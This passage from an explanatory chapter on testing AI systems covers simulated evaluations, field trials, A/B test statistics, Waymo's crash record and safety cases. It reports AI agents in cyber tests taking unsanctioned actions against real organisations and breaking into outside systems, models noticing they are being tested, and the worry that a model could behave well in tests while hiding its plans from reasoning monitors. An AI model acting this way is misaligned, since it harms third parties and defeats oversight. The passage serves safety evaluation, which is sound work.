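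For the coding row in the table, OpenAI instead started from real work, using 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model produce that turn, while another model simulated the tools. Because the conversations are real, they contain far fewer signs of a test.

To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation. That is a good result, but Astra may notice things that Sol misses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI gives less weight to the comparison with the original records because several models had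 produced them.

OpenAI also repeated its comparison using only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on these tasks, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though awareness that didn't appear in the reasoning still could.

Even a well-isolated computer can contain clues about who runs it. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

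### When the test environment isn't closed

The most realistic test would put the agent on the real internet, where it could do actual harm. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

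The agents did not break out of the sandbox, which protected AISI's own systems but let agents connect to outside systems over the network. AISI had judged the risk of this open connection acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision soon enough as models improved.

The instructions were also incomplete. They named the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, according to OpenAI, but AISI had not told the agents that the internet was off limits. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible by the intended route. Flawed instructions can't fully explain the agents' unsanctioned actions, because agents also took such actions in some runs where the instructions were complete.

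An open internet connection also weakens the statistics, because resetting the sandbox after each run doesn't remove what an agent has posted online. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so the 122 runs were not independent.

Other tests reached real systems by mistake. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security reports that an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and left connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in a test by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, the models broke into a real website that had the same name as the test's fictional company.

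Testers could prevent much of this with ordinary precautions. Before each run, a program can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if it gets a response. They can give invented companies web addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register. AISI now requires a reason for any internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also concludes that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits.

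Testers can keep some realism by copying the tools an agent needs into the sandbox, but they can't copy everything. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran a later exercise, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, took control of the network in all 12 runs. This result implies a success rate of at least 78% in this exercise, with 95% confidence.

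The simulated network had no real users, no cloud services and no security team to respond to an attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would succeed against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

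## Field trials and staged release

A simulation includes only the users, patients and traffic that its makers thought to include, so developers also run field trials, which test systems in real use. The Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions trials of face recognition, driverless cars, farming advice and tutoring software, and notes that they vary greatly in method, number of users and documentation. Developers usually start with trials in which the system's mistakes can't hurt anyone, then increase people's exposure to the system as evidence accumulates.

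### Shadow operation and supervised pilots

In shadow operation, the system runs on live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. A car company might install a new version of its braking network in 1,000 customers' cars and record when it would have braked, while the old version stays in control. Suppose the new version would have braked hard 40 times over a million kilometres when the car passed safely without braking. Those are probably false alarms, and the engineers have found them without exposing drivers to them. The inputs come from customers' own roads and weather, so the engineers don't have to guess the operational profile.

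Shadow operation can show what a system would have done, but not what would have happened as a result. This is a serious gap for the medical chatbot. A shadow version can answer a patient's first question, but the patient sees the old version's reply and responds to that, so the developers never find out what the patient would have told the new version next.

In a small supervised pilot, the system's outputs take effect while a trained person watches. Twenty cars might drive with safety drivers at the wheel, or a nurse might approve each of a chatbot's answers before the patient sees it. The results therefore reflect both the system and the supervisor. If the safety drivers take over 12 times and the cars hit nothing, nobody knows how many of those 12 situations would otherwise have ended in a collision.

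Researchers can at least avoid blaming the supervisor for the software's crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted a crash as automated even if a supervisor had grabbed the controls just before it.

Pilots are also small. After 500 consultations without a dangerous answer, the rate of dangerous answers could still be 0.6%. Without a comparison group, the developers can't tell whether the chatbot helped patients recover, since most people with colds get better anyway.

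### Staged release and A/B tests

In a staged release, a company gives the system to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and decides beforehand which results would halt the release. Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a day. A one-week first stage with 1% of users would cover 7,000 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 would show up about 70 times, compared with 7,000 times in the same week under an immediate full release. But a fault that affects one in 10,000 has a 50% chance of not appearing in the first stage.

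A staged release is good at limiting the harm from a faulty version but poor at identifying the causes of problems. If complaints rise after a stage released in January, the new version may be worse, or flu season may have caused the increase. If the first users were volunteers, they may also be more careful than later users.

An A/B test removes these doubts. The company randomly assigns users to version A or version B and runs both over the same period, so flu season affects both groups alike. A difference too large to be chance must come from the version.

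The number of users this takes follows from the standard error. If each group has n users and a share p of them has a bad result, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For that, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

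If 10% of users get unacceptable advice and the company wants to detect a change of 2 percentage points, it needs 16 × 0.1 × 0.9/0.02² = 3,600 users in each group. To detect a change of 1 point, it needs 14,400. Detecting rare harms takes far more users. If a dangerous answer reaches one user in 10,000 with the old version and two in 10,000 with the new one, the same formula, using the average of the two rates, gives about 240,000 users in each group.

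The company should assign each user to one version, rather than assigning each conversation separately, because someone who switches between versions brings expectations from one to the other. An A/B test compares only the two versions, so it can't show whether both are worse than no chatbot. Companies tend to measure what they already record, such as ratings and return visits, which can favour a chatbot that tells worried people what they want to hear.

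### A trial of chatbots with the public

A randomised trial also assigns people by chance, but it can compare using a system with what people would do without it. The investigators choose the outcome and the analysis in advance. The trial shows how access to the system changes that outcome, but not whether the change came from the model, the screen design or the users.

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups used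 a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

The models named conditions well when given the full scenario directly, but most of that success did not carry over to the participants' answers.

| Where the researchers looked | Responses with at least one relevant condition |
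|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 90.8–99.2% |
| Anywhere in the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7–73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because participants left out necessary information, as they did in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The model also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, it correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second drop came when participants had to choose among the model's suggestions, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions on their final lists, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than chance.

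The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action. But by the formula above, comparing 600 responses with 600 reliably detects only differences of about 8 points or more, so a small benefit or harm is still possible.

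Benchmarks and simulated patients would both have failed to predict these results. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Its results for each scenario were also unrelated to those of the human users.

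The participants weren't ill, and people with a real headache might describe it more fully, or panic. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. A newer chatbot may ask better questions, but people will probably still leave out symptoms they don't know are important. A developer can't tell how well a new model handles those omissions without testing it with people.

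### AI-supported mammography

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI used by professionals. Normally two radiologists read each breast X-ray. In the AI group, software assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results, for 105,915 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

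Earlier results had shown 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

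There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group met the investigators' preset non-inferiority margin of 20% because the upper limit, 1.18, is below 1.20. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading isn't much worse on this outcome, but doesn't establish that it's better.

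Even with over 100,000 women, the main result depends on about 175 interval cancers, roughly 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. These figures imply that screening caught about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers caught by screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening would have found, and some may be harmless. The increase in sensitivity came from invasive cancers rather than those still confined to where they started, which is reassuring, but only longer follow-up could show how many of the extra diagnoses helped.

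Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come with more false alarms. All these results apply to the whole screening procedure, so they don't show how the software would perform alone, or in a country where only one radiologist reads each scan.

### A developer trial that became harder to run

In early 2025, METR, which measures models' time horizons, ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

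A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR is more concerned that the trial probably underestimates how much AI helps.

By then, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one such task and another that takes ten hours either way. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 12, but if the developer submits only the second task, the trial will show no benefit.

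Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because it happens after people have decided what to submit. Later, one developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and others ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment worse.

Based partly on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it considers the new data very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials with fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. Developers then couldn't hold back only the tedious tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise for the same number of people.

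### Waymo's crash record

Once a system is in wide use, its makers can compare its service record with a human benchmark. This comparison covers far more use than a trial, but it isn't randomized. With self-driving cars, for example, a lower crash rate may come from easier roads, newer vehicles or different reporting, as well as from better driving.

Waymo has the largest published record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

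| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Three is a small count, but if chance were the only source of error, the 95% interval for the reduction would still be about 85% to 99%.

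Human drivers don't report every crash, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. The American road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, that rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows, which probably makes its record look slightly worse by comparison.

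Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or the vehicles involved. An average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with crashed Waymo cars per mile makes Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should. Waymo counts vehicles in both rates.

Crash rates vary widely within a city, so a taxi service should be compared with human drivers on the same mix of roads. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a taxi service does three fifths of its driving downtown, people driving the same mix of roads would average 4.4, so a taxi crash rate of 2.8 would be 36% lower than the human rate. Waymo adjusts its benchmark in this way and leaves out freeways. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage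 data are annual averages.

Teoh and colleagues independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They read the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Only 22% of the crashes involving driverless and supervised test vehicles met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

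The results varied by city. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction in San Francisco, its best result for injury crashes of any city. Part of the gap between the two San Francisco figures arises because Waymo counts only injury crashes and uses later data, and its adjustment for busy streets may also contribute.

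The study's method is independent, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and its own crash reports. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is also subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

Critics also dispute the benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that average traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection weakens the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but it matters less to a city that wants to know what would happen if Waymo's taxis replaced some of its current traffic. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary figures can serve as publicity and understate unusual failures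 and traffic jams.

Real-world use reveals failures that an average can hide. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle hit her and threw her into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down both programmes. They also mention a crash, now under federal investigation, in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. That crash is compatible with 93% fewer pedestrian injuries overall, but a weakness around schools would still need fixing.

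Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's software also changed over the several years it took to drive those miles, so they aren't a test of the version now on the road.

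### The limits of field trials

Participants in the chatbot trial gave informed consent, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless car hasn't, and may not know a trial is under way. Investigators can reduce the risk by asking an independent committee to check the results during the trial and stop it if one group is doing much worse. They need to plan these checks in advance, as with any test that may stop early.

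A short trial can overstate a system's benefit, because over-reliance can take months to develop. It can also understate the benefit if people need months to learn to use the system well.

The groups in a trial can influence each other as well. If half the doctors in a clinic use a chatbot, they may pass on what they learn to the other half, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Investigators can avoid this by assigning whole clinics, but patients of the same clinic, like benchmark questions about the same passage, tend to have similar results. With m patients per clinic and a correlation ρ between their results, the required sample grows by a factor of

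1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 patients per clinic and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 3, so each group needs about 10,700 people instead of 3,600, or 107 clinics.

Results from one place may not hold in another. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, so its record is no evidence about winter driving in Minneapolis, and more miles in Phoenix wouldn't change that.

AI systems can also change before a trial's results are published. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The chatbot trial took over a year to go from data collection to publication. A hospital that buys a newer version has to decide whether the old result still applies. If the maker has changed only the display, it probably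 does. If the maker has retrained the model, the hospital could first run the new version in shadow operation on recent scans and review the cases where the two versions disagree.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring continues the trial with more people and for longer, so it can detect rare harms, changes in use and the effects of updates. Like the trial, it needs a defined outcome, a count of how often the system was used, and something to compare the result with.

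Suppose doctors review a random sample of 1,000 of the chatbot's answers each week, and normally find 2% unacceptable. The weekly figure will vary by chance, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. If the hospital investigates whenever the doctors find 34 or more bad answers, it will have a false alarm only once every several years. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the hospital has about an 85% chance of noticing in the first week.

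The alarm doesn't identify the cause, so a company can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for comparison. If results get worse for both groups at once, the questions have probably changed. If they get worse only on the new version, the update is probably the cause. This is reasonable while the old version is still acceptable, but not after the company has found a dangerous fault in it.

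Incident reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but calculating a failure rate also requires a record of use. American law requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They also had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents because companies had reported many crashes more than once. They consider reading reports one by one unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) therefore calls for better federal monitoring.

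Chatbots are harder to monitor than cars. People notice a car crash, but a patient who stays at home because of a chatbot's bad advice may never connect the outcome with that advice. The developer sees the conversation but not what happened next. To find out, it would have to follow up with a sample of users or, with their consent, link their conversations to medical records.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to plan and carry out monitoring after release. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

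### The law on real-world tests

Article 60 of the AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk systems on people before release. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The developer must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority. In most member states, the test may go ahead if the authority approves it or doesn't answer within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and may be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some police uses, and may withdraw without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

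A year is long enough for most A/B tests but too short to measure an outcome such as interval cancer. The condition about reversing outputs suits a program that ranks job applications, because a person can rank them again, but it doesn't suit a driving system, because nobody can undo an emergency stop on a motorway.

As passed in 2024, Article 60 covered a list of sensitive uses but not AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws. The European Commission proposed extending the article to many of those products, including machinery and medical devices, in its draft of the amendments that the EU adopted in 2026.

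Trials of medical AI also have their own rules. In the EU, software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device, and a study that tests its safety or performance on patients is a clinical investigation. The organisers must obtain an ethical review and the patients' informed consent, and must report serious harm. The international standard ISO 14155 describes good practice for such studies. In the United States, a study of a device that poses a significant risk needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration and an ethics board, while a study of a less risky device usually needs only the board's approval.

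These duties depend on the maker's stated purpose. A company that sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claims for it may not have to run a clinical investigation, even if many people use it for medical advice. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month.

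## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A developer deciding whether to release a system usually has some evidence from each of the methods described so far, but none of it is conclusive. A safety case sets out the argument that these results together show the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers split the main claim into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as test results. They then write an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the claim might be that the braking system stops the car for adults who cross in daylight, and the evidence might be 300 test-track runs without a failure. In the argument, the engineers have to show that the test crossings resemble those on real roads and that the tested software is the same as the software in customers' cars.

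Writers of safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework that puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Even if the system failed every hacking test, a reader would still need to know why those tests cover the attacks that matter.

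According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965. The aerospace, car and healthcare industries followed. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. By 2014, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

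British regulators generally set a goal and let the operator argue how it has met that goal. For many risks the goal is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the operator may stop reducing a risk once further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a second camera would add £50 to the price of each car and prevent one serious injury per 100,000 cars. Preventing each injury would cost £5 million, and somebody has to decide whether that is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

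Two frameworks adapt safety cases to machine learning. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address, but sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test score. AMLAS, from the University of York, covers the learned component of a larger system. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

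### A published case for pedestrian braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows AMLAS from start to finish for a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator and operates on country roads. Even this narrow operating domain required 34 separate items of evidence.

They identified two main hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. They rated the first as more severe, but the second as harder for the driver to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can't undo a sudden stop. They then turned the hazards into numerical requirements for images in which the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision. Within 50 metres, the network may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it may miss a pedestrian more than once in no more than 1% of sequences of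 five consecutive images.

A network that met the first requirement could easily fail the second. If it missed 7% of pedestrians, independently in each image, it would miss two or more images in 4.2% of the sequences. In practice, misses probably cluster because consecutive images look almost the same, so engineers have to test both requirements.

The network is also allowed at most one false detection per 1,000 images. At ten images a second, that is one for every 100 seconds in which the radar reports something on a collision course. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often the radar makes such reports on real roads, which a simulator can't establish. Borg and colleagues adapted their figures from an earlier project on pedestrian crossings, and they warn that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle.

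### Working through the braking example

A case for a real car needs a wider set of claims. Suppose the manufacturer decides before testing that "acceptably safe" means that drivers with the system injure fewer pedestrians than drivers without it, and that the car brakes hard without cause no more than once per 100,000 km. The operating domain again includes wet roads. All the results in this table are invented.

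| Claim | Evidence | Strength | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification covers every serious hazard | Review by a panel of experts | Judgement | The panel thought of everything important |
| A slight change in brightness doesn't hide a pedestrian | Local robustness proofs for 1,000 photographs | Proof, near those photographs | The car's computer does the same arithmetic as the verifier |
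| The car stops short of any stationary obstacle that the radar reports in time | Verified filter | Proof | The radar is accurate and the car slows at 4 m/s² or more |
| Brake commands arrive within 0.2 seconds | 3,000 hardware-in-the-loop runs, none late | At most 0.1% late, with 95% confidence | The test bench loads the computer as heavily as real traffic does |
| The car stops for pedestrians in the listed scenarios | Simulation and 300 clean track runs | At most 1% failures on the track, with 95% confidence | The list includes the scenarios that matter |
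| The car rarely brakes hard without cause | 300,000 km of shadow operation without a false alarm | At most one per 100,000 km, with 95% confidence | Other customers' roads are similar |
| Drivers with the system injure fewer pedestrians | One-year randomised field trial | Statistical bound | Later drivers and traffic resemble those in the trial |
| The car copes with situations that nobody has listed | None before release | None | None |

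Comparing the assumptions can reveal contradictions. If the proof of the filter had assumed a deceleration of 6 m/s², as on a dry road, it wouldn't have covered the wet roads in the operating domain. A run-time monitor can check the assumption of 4 m/s² while the car is in use.

The field trial is the most relevant evidence in the table but the hardest to get. Suppose five cars in 10,000 injure a pedestrian each year without the system, and three in 10,000 with it. The manufacturer would need about 160,000 cars in each group to detect the difference reliably, according to the formula for A/B tests. It will probably have to release the car based on the evidence in the other rows and treat this claim as unproven until enough cars are on the road.

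### Claims that no method reaches

No method can show that the car will cope with situations nobody has listed. Engineers can use shadow operation to estimate how often new kinds of situations turn up, but not how dangerous the next one will be. The first row has a similar weakness, because a panel can add hazards to a list but can't show that the list is complete.

The manufacturer also can't show before release that fatal errors are rare enough, as the 275-million-mile calculation for driverless cars showed. No test today can cover how people will drive in five years, when they may rely on the system more.

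Engineers should record these gaps as residual risk, the risk that remains after they have done what they can. Feakins and colleagues explain that a named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept it or pay for more safeguards. Recording a gap keeps readers from overlooking it among pages of good results, though it doesn't in itself make the car safer.

### How doubt adds up

Many of the claims in the table are necessary, so the argument for the whole car fails if any of them is false. Suppose three necessary claims each have a 5% chance of being false. If no two of them can be false at once, the chance that at least one is false is 15%. If they are independent, it is

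1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

If three claims each have a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is as low as 5% only if all three are always false together. Engineers rarely know how the claims are related, so the cautious choice is to add the chances. Eight such claims would give a total of up to 40%. To keep the total below 5%, each of the eight would need a chance of about 0.6% or less.

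These chances are hard to obtain. A 95% confidence limit doesn't provide them, and even a proven claim can be false in practice if, for example, the brakes are worn. The engineers have to estimate how likely each assumption is to hold, and their estimates may be poor. The sum is still useful because it shows that eight claims that each look fairly solid can together make a weak case.

If a claim turns out to be false, the car may still be safe, but the engineers have lost their reason for saying so.

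### When two methods share a flaw

Engineers often support one claim with two methods, as with the simulation and track tests in the table. Suppose each method has a 10% chance of missing a particular dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%.

But both sets of tests use the same scenario list. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the list leaves out the situation that triggers the fault, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Both methods would then miss the fault, however well they are carried out. The other 2 percentage points of each method's 10% chance of missing the fault come from its own errors, which rarely coincide with the other's. Adding the track tests therefore reduces the chance of missing the fault only from 10% to about 8%.

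The track tests are still worth running, because they can reveal errors in the simulator. To find gaps in the list, engineers need a source that doesn't depend on it, such as crash reports, insurance claims or shadow operation. The same problem arises when a panel of doctors and an automatic grader both favour confident answers, or when a learned simulator and a driving network share training data.

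Safeguards can share flaws too. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and describes several layers of protection, so that another may prevent harm if one fails. But a model that recognises tests might behave well in them and also leave its plans out of its written reasoning, where a monitor would look for them. Tests of its intentions and monitoring of its reasoning could then fail together.

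### The order of work

It makes sense to start with checks that are cheap and can't hurt anyone. For the braking system, the engineers could begin with the hazard review, the proofs, and the tests on stored images. Simulation, bench tests and track tests would follow, then shadow operation, and finally letting the system brake cars on public roads. If simulation catches eight of ten faulty versions overnight, the track crew has only two faulty versions to test, and other drivers may never encounter any of them.

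Like benchmarks, quick checks become weaker evidence when engineers keep using them to improve the system. AMLAS therefore requires a final test on data that did not influence training, and engineers can also hold back some simulated scenarios for final testing.

Training and testing the most capable AI models can be risky, so a review just before release comes too late. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. It first did smaller training runs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.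 During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it doesn't yet have good evidence about how the model will behave.

### When to repeat a check

A safety case has to change along with the system. Which checks the engineers repeat depends on which assumptions the change affects.

| Change | Checks to repeat | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Proofs about the network, benchmarks, simulation, track tests, shadow operation | Proof of the filter, brake measurements, records of how often scenarios occur |
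| New harness or control unit | Proofs that depend on its arithmetic, delay tests, benchmarks, tests of agents | Records of how often scenarios occur |
| New country or group of users | Hazard review, scenario frequencies, shadow operation, field trials | Proofs about the network, delay tests |

A new use can affect a safety case as much as new software can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited use by employees, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

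Performance can also decline even when the developer has changed nothing. ISO/IEC call this "concept drift" when it happens because the statistical properties of the input data change over time. Monitoring after release may detect the decline, but a fixed review date is useful in case it doesn't. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

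### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could use to show that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause one, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to the judgement of credible AI advisers.

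The evidence tends to get weaker from one argument to the next. Developers can test inability fairly directly, but they lose that argument as models improve. They can test control by attacking their own sandboxes, though a more capable model may find a gap they missed. To argue that a model is trustworthy, they need to know how it behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. To argue from deference, they need to have already shown that the advisers are trustworthy.

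Feakins and colleagues object that much of this work focuses on the decision to deploy a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and that a lack of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI partly met this objection with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover containment, live monitoring and training that discourages bad behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans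 to make training AI models safer* points out that they don't cover use by employees or customers.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that they work by listing risks. The braking case has the same weakness, but it is more serious here because a very capable model may find a way to cause harm that its developers haven't imagined.

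### The Nimrod Review and the replies to it

The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to persuade. In 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left about 40% of the hazards unresolved.

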